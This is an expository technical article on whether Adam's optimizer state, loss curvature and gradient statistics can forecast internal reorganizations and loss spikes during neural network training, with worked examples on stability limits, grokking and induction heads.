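# Optimizer state as an early warning of internal reorganization during neural network training

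## What an optimizer records, and what would count as a warning

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a procedure called an optimizer adjusts them in thousands or millions of small steps until the network does well on a collection of examples. For most of training the network improves gradually, but occasionally it changes how it computes its outputs within a short stretch of steps. It might replace memorized answers with a general rule, or acquire a mechanism for copying patterns from earlier in a text. Such a change is an internal reorganization. Researchers often call a fast one a phase change, by loose analogy with melting ice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the analogy is only qualitative unless someone specifies a scaling limit and an order parameter, which a physicist would want before calling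 anything a phase transition.

Developers mostly discover reorganizations by testing what the network does at checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights, so they find a change only after it has happened. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares analyzing a finished model to an autopsy, and argues for studying training as it happens so that developers can step in while an unwanted mechanism is still forming. Training also produces running averages of gradients, measures of how noisy the gradients are, and measures of how sharply the loss curves, none of which require a behavioural test. If some of these moved reliably before a reorganization, they would provide an early warning that takes little compute.

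### One training step

A step begins with a batch of examples. The network produces an output for each, and a loss function scores the outputs, with lower scores for better ones. In a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so a probability of 0.25 costs about 1.39. Next comes the gradient, $g$: one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Plain gradient descent then moves every weight $\theta$ against its gradient,

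$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size.

Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, adds some memory. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, give each weight two running averages, a first moment $m$ of the gradient and a second moment $v$ of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2.$$

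Both start at zero, which biases them low at first, so Adam divides each by a correction that fades with time, and then takes the step:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The default settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The numbers $m$ and $v$ are the optimizer state. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ makes the step insensitive to the overall scale of the gradient, since multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies both the numerator and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by ten.

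After the gradient changes, that cancellation holds only once both averages have adjusted. For example, a single weight's gradient might stay at exactly 1 for long enough that $m = v = 1$ and the bias corrections are negligible, then jump to 10 and stay there.

| Steps since the jump | Gradient | $m$ | $v$ | $\sqrt{v}$ | Update, in units of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
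| 1 | 10 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.71 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.44 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 3.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.86 | 1.99 | 1.41 | 4.87 |
| 17 | 10 | 8.50 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 5.20 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.00 | 10.43 | 3.23 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.00 | 63.60 | 7.97 | 1.25 |

The first moment covers half the distance to its new value in about 7 steps. The second moment takes about 693 steps, and after a thousand it is still well short of its final value of 100. While it catches up, Adam takes steps up to five times their normal size. Kingma and Ba describe the step as approximately bounded by $\eta$, which is reasonable for steady gradients. For the extreme case of a single gradient after a run of zeros, they give an upper bound of about $3.2\,\eta$ at the default settings. A sustained jump produces steps larger than that, because $m$ accumulates several large gradients while $v$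 has barely moved.

The lag matters for anyone hoping to use $v$ as a warning. Unrolled, the recursion is

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta_2^{\,t-i}\, g_i^2,$$

a weighted sum of past squared gradients and nothing else. If $v$ moves ahead of a reorganization, the gradients moved earlier still, and someone watching the raw gradients had the chance to see it first, though through more noise. How late $v$ runs is also a matter of settings. At $\beta_2 = 0.98$ the half-life drops from 693 steps to 34, so a lead time (the number of steps between a signal and the change it is meant to announce) from one experiment need not carry over to another.

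A large $v$ is also ambiguous. A gradient that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ gives $v = 1$, and so does a gradient fixed at $+1$. The ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ distinguishes the two cases, because $m$ stays within about 0.05 of zero in the first and approaches 1 in the second. Kingma and Ba call this a signal-to-noise ratio, though they acknowledge that they are slightly abusing the term.

$v$ is a blurred record, but it also sets the size of the next step, so a stale value can change the course of training. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace sudden surges in training loss to this kind of lag.

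### Curvature and the 2/η limit

The gradient gives the slope of the loss. The curvature is how fast that slope changes. With many weights, describing it takes a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, in the strict sense used in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021).

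Sharpness limits how large a step gradient descent can safely take, and one dimension is enough to see why. Let the loss be $f(x) = \tfrac12 a x^2 + bx + c$ with $a > 0$. The curvature is $a$ everywhere, the minimum sits at $x^* = -b/a$, and the gradient at $x$ is $ax + b = a(x - x^*)$. One step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} - x^* = (1-\eta a)(x_t - x^*),$$

so each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta a$. The distance shrinks if that factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which for positive $a$ means

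$$a < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

Above the limit the factor is below $-1$, and $x$ jumps from one side of the valley to the other, landing farther out each time. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a curvature of 20. At $\eta = 0.09$ the limit is 22.2 and the factor is $-0.8$, so ten steps shrink the error to about a tenth. At $\eta = 0.11$ the limit is 18.2 and the factor is $-1.2$, so ten steps multiply the error by about six. In many dimensions the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector, and gradient descent diverges if the curvature along any one of them exceeds the limit. Momentum changes the limit, which becomes $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ for classical momentum with parameter $\beta$. For Adam the relevant matrix is the preconditioned Hessian, the Hessian rescaled by the second moment and the momentum.

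A real network's loss is not quadratic. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set, and found that sharpness tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$. In one run on 5,000 small images, with $\eta = 0.01$ and so a limit of 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction as soon as sharpness crossed the limit. The oscillations were at first too small to show in the loss. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then began to fall again, unevenly, while sharpness stayed at or just above the limit for the rest of training.

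So the crossing did come about 200 steps before a spike, but it is nearly useless as a standing warning, because at every reasonable learning rate on this kind of task the network crosses the limit and stays there. The learning-rate schedule also affects sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through a run, which raises the limit, sharpness immediately began rising again. An observer who didn't know the schedule could easily mistake that rise for a sign of internal reorganization.

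Ordinary training uses small random batches, and Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness does not settle at any fixed value under such training. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites later work by Andreyev and Beneventano, who found that the limit applies instead to batch sharpness, which measures curvature along the directions of the batch gradients. The $2/\eta$ limit on sharpness applies to full-batch gradient descent and must be adapted before it is used for a language model's training run.

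### What each quantity costs

People will rarely use an alarm that slows training badly. The times in the table are per checkpoint, and *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) measured them on a network with only 405,000 parameters.

| Availability | Quantity | What it measures | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already stored | First and second moments, $m$ and $v$ | Running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient | None |
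| Nearly free | Gradient norm | Length of the whole gradient vector | One sum per step |
| Nearly free | Gradient noise scale | How much the gradients of different examples disagree, relative to their average | Small, where training already computes gradients on separate parts of the batch |
| Extra passes | Sharpness and other curvature | Second derivatives of the loss | Repeated gradient-like computations; about 1 second |
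| Extra passes | Commutator defect | How far apart two gradient steps leave the weights when taken in one order and then in the other | Additional gradient steps on copies of the weights |
| Extra passes | Local learning coefficient (LLC) | Effective complexity of the model, from the loss near its current weights | A sampling run of 500 steps; about 11 seconds |

Similar measures can take much longer than a second to compute. Another of Billa's quantities, the effective rank of the gradients of individual examples, took about 85 seconds per checkpoint. That adds up to nearly five hours over the 206 checkpoints of one run, for a model that is tiny by current standards.

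### Circuits, grokking and induction heads

The table describes only the optimizer. The changes to forecast happen in the network's computation, which researchers describe in terms of circuits. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network and proposed that it consists of features, such as a wheel detector, connected by weights into circuits. A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a car by combining the outputs of wheel and window detectors. They presented this idea as deliberately speculative, and its terms have since become the field's working vocabulary.

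Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97 and held back the other half. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within a thousand steps. On the held-out half, there was very little sign of generalization until step 100,000, and accuracy approached the same level only near step one million. Someone tracking only training accuracy would have thought learning had finished at step 1,000. This run is an extreme case because Power and colleagues left out weight decay, a steady pull on the weights towards zero, to show how late generalization can begin.

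The circuit for a related task is known in detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 60 plus 70 is 17. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the two angles with trigonometric identities, and reads off the answer from the total rotation. It does this at five different frequencies at once. Removing those five frequencies cut performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

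An induction head is a circuit in language models that continues a repeated pattern. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". The simplest version uses two attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer. The first head marks each token with the token that came before it. The second uses those marks to find the token that followed the earlier "cat" and copies it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads form abruptly in every multi-layer model they studied, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve showed a small bump, the only place in training where it was not convex.

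### How abrupt a change looks depends on the metric

Words like "abruptly" need care because the same improvement can look sudden on one measure and smooth on another. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularized the idea that abilities appear suddenly in larger models, contained a hint of this. The loss on the correct answers kept improving at model sizes where accuracy was still close to random.

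In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the hint into a general objection. Suppose a correct answer is $L$ tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently. Exact-match accuracy is then about $p^L$. For a five-token answer, as $p$ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, accuracy rises from 0.1% to 3%, 33% and 77%. On a 100-question test, the model would appear to score zero for a long time and then improve suddenly, even if $p$ rose gradually. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had annotated on a large benchmark collection appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They studied jumps between models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies during a single training run.

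The objection explains a lot, but not everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored checkpoints on two exam-style benchmarks with continuous measures, but performance still began to improve only once pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random seed and found that their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous error score. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that sharp transitions also appear in per-example losses and internal representations, but leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

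Whether a signal counts as an early warning depends on how the event is dated. Billa counts a task as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row. The log-probability of the correct answer crosses its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy is typically between 0 and 15%. Billa's smallest model acquired a mid-level version of modular arithmetic at step 6,500 by the accuracy rule. At those ratios, the log-probability rule would put the event somewhere between steps 430 and 2,200, so a signal at step 3,000 would come before the event under the accuracy rule but after it under the log-probability rule. Billa prefers accuracy because it has a plain meaning (the model gets the task right more often than not). That seems reasonable, but it lengthens every lead time measured from the acquisition date.

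Nanda and colleagues show a deeper version of the same problem. They knew the finished circuit for modular addition, so they tracked it through training by computing the loss with only its five key frequencies left in, or with only those taken out. Both measures showed steady progress well before test accuracy jumped at around step 10,000. The network memorized first, then built the general circuit while the memorized answers were still in place. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, and test accuracy rose sharply during that removal. So a signal that appears while the circuit is forming comes before the change in behaviour and may still be useful, but it detects a reorganization already under way rather than forecasting one.

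### What would count as a warning

The timing test is whether a signal comes before, with or after the change, and the answer has to specify which change and how it was measured. People often mistake two curves that bend at about the same place on a plot for evidence that one predicts the other. Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely anyone can determine the order of events. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time for their large models, and they caution that co-occurrence at that resolution is weak evidence. The lead time should also start when an observer could have recognized the signal. For instance, the lowest point of a curve is visible only after the curve has turned back up, and a running average adds further delay.

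A threshold chosen after a run proves little, because almost any fluctuating curve crosses some level shortly before the event. A researcher who can also choose the layer, the smoothing and the quantity will nearly always find such a crossing. Fixing the rule on some runs and applying it unchanged to others avoids this problem. The $2/\eta$ limit is unusual because its value is known from theory before training starts.

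A false alarm is a signal that no relevant change follows. Measuring the false alarm rate requires runs without such a change, so a study can't consist only of networks that grok. Suitable runs are not hard to find. Power and colleagues found that on some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the equations. In Nanda and colleagues' setting, removing regularization, such as weight decay, prevented grokking. But Power and colleagues' division run grokked without weight decay, so a researcher has to confirm in each setting that the runs chosen for comparison don't undergo the change.

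A signal should also beat a trivial baseline, such as the step count. Induction heads formed in the same window of training across many model sizes, so the rule "expect them after about 2.5 billion tokens" predicts them fairly well, and any optimizer-side signal for them has to improve on it. Grokking is harder to predict from the step count. On one of Power and colleagues' tasks, with about a quarter to a third of the data used for training, removing one further percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by between five and eight, so a forecast in steps from one run would be badly off for a run with a different training fraction.

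The last test is whether an observer can use the signal to predict that a change is coming, when it will come, or what it will be. Often a signal supports only some of these predictions. When sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, an observer can predict that full-batch gradient descent is about to become unstable, and along which direction in weight space, but not what the network will compute afterwards. Nanda and colleagues' measures identify precisely which circuit is growing, but computing them requires the five key frequencies, which the researchers read off the network after it had finished learning.

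## Adam's second moment before loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden, large rise in training loss that usually subsides. Stored optimizer state is a better early warning of spikes than of any other event in this field, mainly because it helps cause them.

The training loss of Google's language model PaLM spiked dozens of times. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) recounts that the PaLM team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not recur. When the team later trained the model on the skipped batches, the loss did not spike. The spikes therefore required both a particular batch and a particular state of the training run.

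Molybog and colleagues trained four models. The ones with 7 and 30 billion parameters never diverged explosively, the one with 65 billion was moderately unstable, and the one with 546 billion spiked prominently, though it mostly recovered within about a dozen steps. They attributed the instability to Adam. If a weight's successive gradients are independent, the updates across a layer should follow a bell curve, and in healthy training they did. If the gradients are correlated over time, many weights can take large steps together in directions that have little to do with reducing the loss. The evidence against Adam specifically was weak, since it was largely that Adam was the one element all the large runs had in common. Later work builds on another of their observations, that gradients and second moments in the early layers could shrink almost to zero and then jump when a large gradient arrived.

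### The stability limit for Adam

Bai and colleagues trace spikes to the second moment $v$, and their argument extends the calculation behind gradient descent's $2/\eta$ limit. Take one weight $\theta$ whose loss has curvature $\lambda$ and a minimum at zero, so that the gradient is $\lambda\theta$. Hold $v$ fixed for now, and ignore $\epsilon$ and the bias corrections. Adam's step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt v}\, m_t, \qquad m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\lambda\theta_t.$$

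The previous step was $\theta_t - \theta_{t-1} = -\frac{\eta}{\sqrt v}\, m_{t-1}$, which lets us eliminate $m$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \Big[1+\beta_1 - (1-\beta_1)\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt v}\Big]\theta_t - \beta_1\theta_{t-1}.$$

This recursion has solutions of the form $r^t$, which die away as long as every root $r$ is smaller than 1 in size. As $\eta\lambda/\sqrt v$ grows, stability fails when one root reaches $-1$, just as it does for gradient descent. Setting $r=-1$ gives

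$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt v} = \frac{2(1+\beta_1)}{1-\beta_1},$$

which is 38 at the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The corresponding number for plain gradient descent is 2. Momentum raises the limit nineteenfold because gradients of alternating sign mostly cancel in $m$.

With many weights, the Hessian $H$ takes the place of $\lambda$, and each weight has its own $v$. Bai and colleagues also fold in the momentum factor, which brings the limit back to $2/\eta$:

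$$\hat H_t = \frac{1}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\right)H_t.$$

The matrix $\hat H_t$ is the preconditioned Hessian. Its first factor is a bias correction that soon reaches 1. Adam becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of $\hat H_t$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Some researchers use an equivalent test that leaves out the momentum factor and compares the largest eigenvalue with $38/\eta$.

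Holding $v$ fixed is an approximation, since Adam changes it at every step. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) had already tested how much this matters in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*. They took $v$ from the middle of one run and retrained the same network with $v$ frozen at those values. The largest preconditioned eigenvalue rose to $38/\eta$ and stayed there. When they let $v$ vary as usual, the eigenvalue settled at the same level, even at $\beta_2 = 0.9$, where $v$ changes quickly and the approximation should be least accurate.

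They named this regime the adaptive edge of stability. As with gradient descent, crossing the stability limit is a poor predictor of spikes on its own, because full-batch Adam spends long periods at the limit without dramatic changes. Ordinary sharpness is also a poor predictor, since under Adam it usually keeps rising even at the limit, while $v$ grows to compensate. A useful predictor therefore has to distinguish harmless periods at the limit from dangerous moves beyond it.

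### How $v$ falls behind

The simplest loss on which Adam spikes is $\tfrac12\theta^2$. Its curvature is 1 everywhere, so the stability condition reduces to $\eta/\sqrt v < 38$. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\sqrt v$ must stay above about 0.00026. But the gradient is $\theta$, which goes to zero as Adam approaches the minimum, and $v$ shrinks with it until the condition fails. Bai and colleagues ran this problem at many learning rates, all far below the point where gradient descent would diverge. In every run, the loss fell steadily while $\eta/\sqrt v$ climbed to about 38, and then the loss rose sharply.

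In the run they examine most closely, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the crossing came at epoch 782 (an epoch here is a single step). The gradient began to grow, and a larger gradient ought to raise $v$ and shorten the steps. For another 63 epochs it didn't. The recursion for $v$ shows why:

$$v_t - v_{t-1} = (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}).$$

The second moment $v$ rises only when the squared gradient $g^2$ exceeds it. After a long period of small gradients, $g^2$ is far below $v$, so the gradient can grow many times over while $v$ continues to shrink. In this run, $\sqrt v$ fell by about 0.5% per epoch, the same rate as if the gradient were zero. At that rate, $\eta/\sqrt v$ rises from 38 to roughly 52 over 63 epochs. The gradient was not large enough to raise $v$ until epoch 845, and then the loss could recover.

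Bai and colleagues call this failure to track the gradient decoupling, and they divide the whole cycle into five stages.

| Stage | Gradient | $v$ | Largest eigenvalue of $\hat H$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable decrease | Shrinking | Shrinking more slowly | Below $2/\eta$ | Falling |
| 2. Preconditioner decay | Very small | Multiplied by about $\beta_2$ each step | Rising towards $2/\eta$ | Still falling |
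| 3. Spike onset | Growing | Still decaying | Above $2/\eta$ | Starts to rise, sometimes after a delay |
| 4. Preconditioner growth | Large | Rising | Coming back down | High |
| 5. Recovery | Shrinking | Large enough for stability | Below $2/\eta$ | Falling |

They proved that this sequence occurs on $\tfrac12\theta^2$ when $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2$ is large enough. They also proved that Adam still loses stability at some point even if the learning rate decays like $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, when $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1.

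The early sign appears in stage 2, when gradients are small, $v$ is falling, and the loss looks excellent. On $\tfrac12\theta^2$, an observer could extrapolate to predict when $\sqrt v$ will cross its critical value. If $\sqrt v is twice that value and shrinking by 0.5% per step, the crossing is about 138 steps away. With the slower decay at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it would be nearly 1,400 steps away. This prediction only works while the gradient stays negligible and the curvature stays constant, which is unlikely in a real network. The experiments test for crossings as they happen and do not test this kind of extrapolation.

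Changing the settings supports the causal explanation. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v$ followed the gradient closely, and the run settled into small oscillations around the limit without a spike. With $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.001, the ratio $\eta/(\sqrt v + \epsilon)$ can never exceed 1, and Adam reduced the loss to about $10^{-300}$. Adagrad, an older optimizer, sums all past squared gradients, so its $v$ never falls and it can't fail in this way.

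### Curvature along the gradient

In one dimension, the loss starts to spike as soon as training crosses the limit, but with many weights the spike can start later. The loss may keep falling until movement along the unstable direction is large enough to outweigh progress along the others.

For gradient descent, the condition for the loss to rise follows from a second-order expansion. One step changes the loss by approximately

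$$-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\, g^\top H g,$$

which is positive exactly when

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}} = \frac{g^\top H g}{\lVert g\rVert^2} > \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

$\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ is the curvature along the gradient. It is an average of the eigenvalues of $H$, each weighted by the share of the squared gradient norm along its eigenvector, so it cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue.

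Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures $2.2/\eta$ and $0.5/\eta$. The largest eigenvalue exceeds the limit of $2/\eta$ from the start, but the average exceeds it only when more than 88% of the squared gradient lies along the steep direction. Each step multiplies the gradient's steep component by $-1.2$ and its shallow component by $0.5$. If the steep component starts at a hundredth of the size of the shallow one, the average takes seven steps to cross the limit, and the loss keeps falling until then.

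The largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian gives an earlier signal of a loss spike, while $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$, the curvature along the gradient, gives a more accurate one. Bai and colleagues compared the two on a small network trained with Adam to fit a sum of two sine waves. The largest eigenvalue exceeded the limit ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times, and only when $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ also exceeded the limit.

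That accuracy is less impressive than it looks. For gradient descent, $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}} > 2/\eta$ is the condition for the next step to raise the loss, so it almost has to coincide with the start of a spike. The connection is looser for Adam, which doesn't step along the current gradient, and replacing $H$ with $\hat H$ is an analogy that needs experimental support. Bai and colleagues also tried the curvature along Adam's actual update, but it crossed the limit only after the spike had begun.

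### From a small network to a language model

The clearest timing comes from a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units, which Bai and colleagues trained on 200 data points with full-batch Adam. Ordinary sharpness levelled off early, but the largest preconditioned eigenvalue kept climbing because $v$ was falling, and it crossed the limit at epoch 179. The curvature along the gradient crossed the limit at epoch 184, and the loss spiked in the same epoch. The loss began to fall again at epoch 206. When they raised $\epsilon$ to 0.1 at epoch 184, the spike disappeared, so even a warning with no lead time can be enough if the response is automatic.

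Next they trained an 8-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters on synthetic reasoning sequences, using batches of 2,048. It spiked seven times. Before each spike, $v$ for the embeddings and for one set of attention weights shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the $\beta_2$ of 0.999. The gradient was not contributing to it at all. But random batches made $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ noisy, and it sometimes poked above the limit without any spike following. They therefore defined a "sustained" version, the smallest of three neighbouring values:

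$$\min\big(\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}(\hat H_{t-1}),\ \lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}(\hat H_t),\ \lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}(\hat H_{t+1})\big).$$

This exceeded $2/\eta$ at all seven spikes and at no other time.

Their largest model was a 187-million-parameter LLaMA-style transformer trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$ it spiked repeatedly, and they examined one spike between steps 14,250 and 14,400. Before that spike, gradients in some layers became small, and then $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ exceeded the limit. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9 or 0.85 made spikes rarer. This suggests that the mechanism operates in a real language model, but one examined spike isn't enough to judge how reliable a warning would be.

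### How much of this is a forecast

The sustained predictor uses the value at step $t+1$, which isn't available at step $t$. A live version must wait for the third consecutive crossing, two steps after the first. Whether any lead time remains depends on how fast the spike grows, and Bai and colleagues don't report lead times for the transformers. They also chose the three-step window after seeing which crossings in this same run were not followed by a spike, so the score of seven out of seven shows only that the predictor fits this run.

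Most of their eigenvalue tracking used full-batch gradients, which take too much computation for any large training run. The computation needed to track the eigenvalue is another obstacle, though perhaps a shrinking one. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) tracked the largest preconditioned eigenvalue during training in models of 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At a deliberately high learning rate, the smallest model stayed stable. In the other two, curvature surged during warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, and both diverged. The paper describes the surges and the instabilities as coinciding and gives no lead time.

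An older and much cheaper signal has a better record as a forecast, at least for catching spikes. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) studied models that learn to match images with captions, and computed

$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\big(g_t^2/v_t\big)}$$

over the weights of a single layer. It needs nothing beyond the gradient and the stored $v$. A value near 1 means that $v$ is up to date, and a value well above 1 means that gradients have outgrown it. In the layer that first processes the image, the ratio passed 2.3 between one and eight steps before 28 of 30 loss spikes.

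The signal's main weakness is its false alarms. The larger of the two models had 76 alarms and 15 loss spikes, 14 of which followed an alarm. The counting rules keep alarms at least ten steps apart, so no spike can account for two of them, and 62 of the 76 alarms (82%) were false. The association is still real, because chance would have matched fewer than 1% of spikes. But the researchers chose their definitions of an alarm and a spike by checking that they looked right on the curves. And when they repeated the analysis on a randomly chosen layer in the middle of the network, no loss spike followed an alarm, so whether $v$ gives useful warning depends on which layer is monitored.

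This ratio and the preconditioned Hessian also signal instability at different times. The ratio for a single weight exceeds 1 exactly when $g^2$ exceeds $v$, which is when $v$ stops falling. On $\tfrac12\theta^2$, this happens around epoch 845, more than 60 epochs after the instability began. In the image models, the ratio exceeded 1 before the visible spike, perhaps because the instability started in one layer and took a few steps to show in the overall loss.

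### Spikes at frontier scale

Lowering $\beta_2$ is the obvious remedy and already common practice, but loss still spikes in large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of open models, all trained with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which gives $v$ a half-life of about 14 steps. The largest has 375 billion parameters and was trained in two phases. The final model's training history contains 83 spikes from the first phase and 71 from the second. Another 222 occurred on branches that the team abandoned when it went back to an earlier checkpoint. Half of the 83 first-phase spikes lasted four steps or fewer.

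*K2-Horizon* also tested whether the gradient norm predicts loss spikes, and found that it does so only in the last ten steps before one. In that window, a rise of one standard deviation (on a log scale) nearly doubled the odds of a spike. Gradient norms from 11 to 100 steps before the spike added no measurable predictive power. The paper does not count even the ten-step signal as a warning, since it may be part of the spike itself. This is the best evidence on large runs so far, and it is discouraging, but it doesn't test the second moment directly. If the early sign is unusually small gradients in a few layers, it could easily fail to show up in the norm of the whole gradient.

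There was probably something to detect before the spike. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from a checkpoint at step 199,500, and of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. When the team resumed from step 196,000 instead, the run passed that point safely. The weights and optimizer state saved at step 199,500 were therefore apparently already likely to produce a spike almost 40 steps later. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) supports this, reporting that ordinary fluctuations in the loss depend only on the order of the data, while the timing of spikes also depends on the initial weights.

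A primed state does not require a lagging $v$. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies slow, unrecoverable rises in loss that appear only after long training, called time-bomb spikes, and attributes them to rounding error. Adam divides each weight's update by its own $\sqrt v$, which makes the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens drift together towards extreme values. Only differences between scores affect the prediction, so a shared drift would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but at 16-bit precision large scores leave too few digits to represent those differences. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, and computing the final layer in 32-bit precision prevented the failures over the training lengths tested. The second moment contributes to these spikes through its unevenness across tokens,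 not its lag, so an alarm based on lag would measure the wrong property.

Chen and colleagues also found that fast spikes became much rarer when the normalization layers, which rescale activations, had adjustable scale factors. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the nature of spikes in large runs as an open problem. These spikes may be crossings of the stability limit, escapes from one basin of the loss into another, or catapults, in which a step size too large for a steep valley moves the weights to a flatter region.

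### Whether a spike is a reorganization

Forecasting loss spikes helps with monitoring a model's capabilities only if the spikes mark changes in how the network computes. Bai and colleagues studied this by training transformers on 1,800 short sequences and testing them on 200 others. They sorted the spikes by how training and test loss changed afterwards.

- **Neutral:** both losses resume their earlier decline.
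- **Benign:** the network had been overfitting, with a low training loss and a high test loss, and after the spike the test loss falls quickly.
- **Malignant:** both losses were low, and afterwards the training loss recovers but the test loss stalls.
- **Catastrophic:** both losses were low, and neither recovers.

A benign spike resembles a reorganization in which a general solution replaces memorized answers. Researchers have described similar instabilities, called slingshots, that occur before grokking. But $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ exceeded $2/\eta$ in all four types of spike, so crossing this threshold doesn't show whether a network is about to generalize or collapse. Bai and colleagues say that telling the types apart remains an open challenge. Their labels also depend on the test loss after the spike and don't identify any circuit that changed.

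Weights can move a long way in a spike without changing what the network computes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* illustrates a catapult with a two-weight model whose loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$. Every point with $w_1w_2 = 1$ is a perfect solution, but the loss is much steeper around some of these points than others. When training starts in a steep region with $\eta = 0.95$, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2.11. The model's output is the product $w_1w_2$, which is the same at every solution, so the spike leads to no new behaviour in this case.

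When a loss spike changes a large model internally, the change may be damage. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes from which a chemistry model never recovered on its own. The largest eigenvalues of the weight matrices in its feedforward layers had varied widely before the spikes but became nearly uniform immediately afterwards. Those in its attention layers varied about as much as before.

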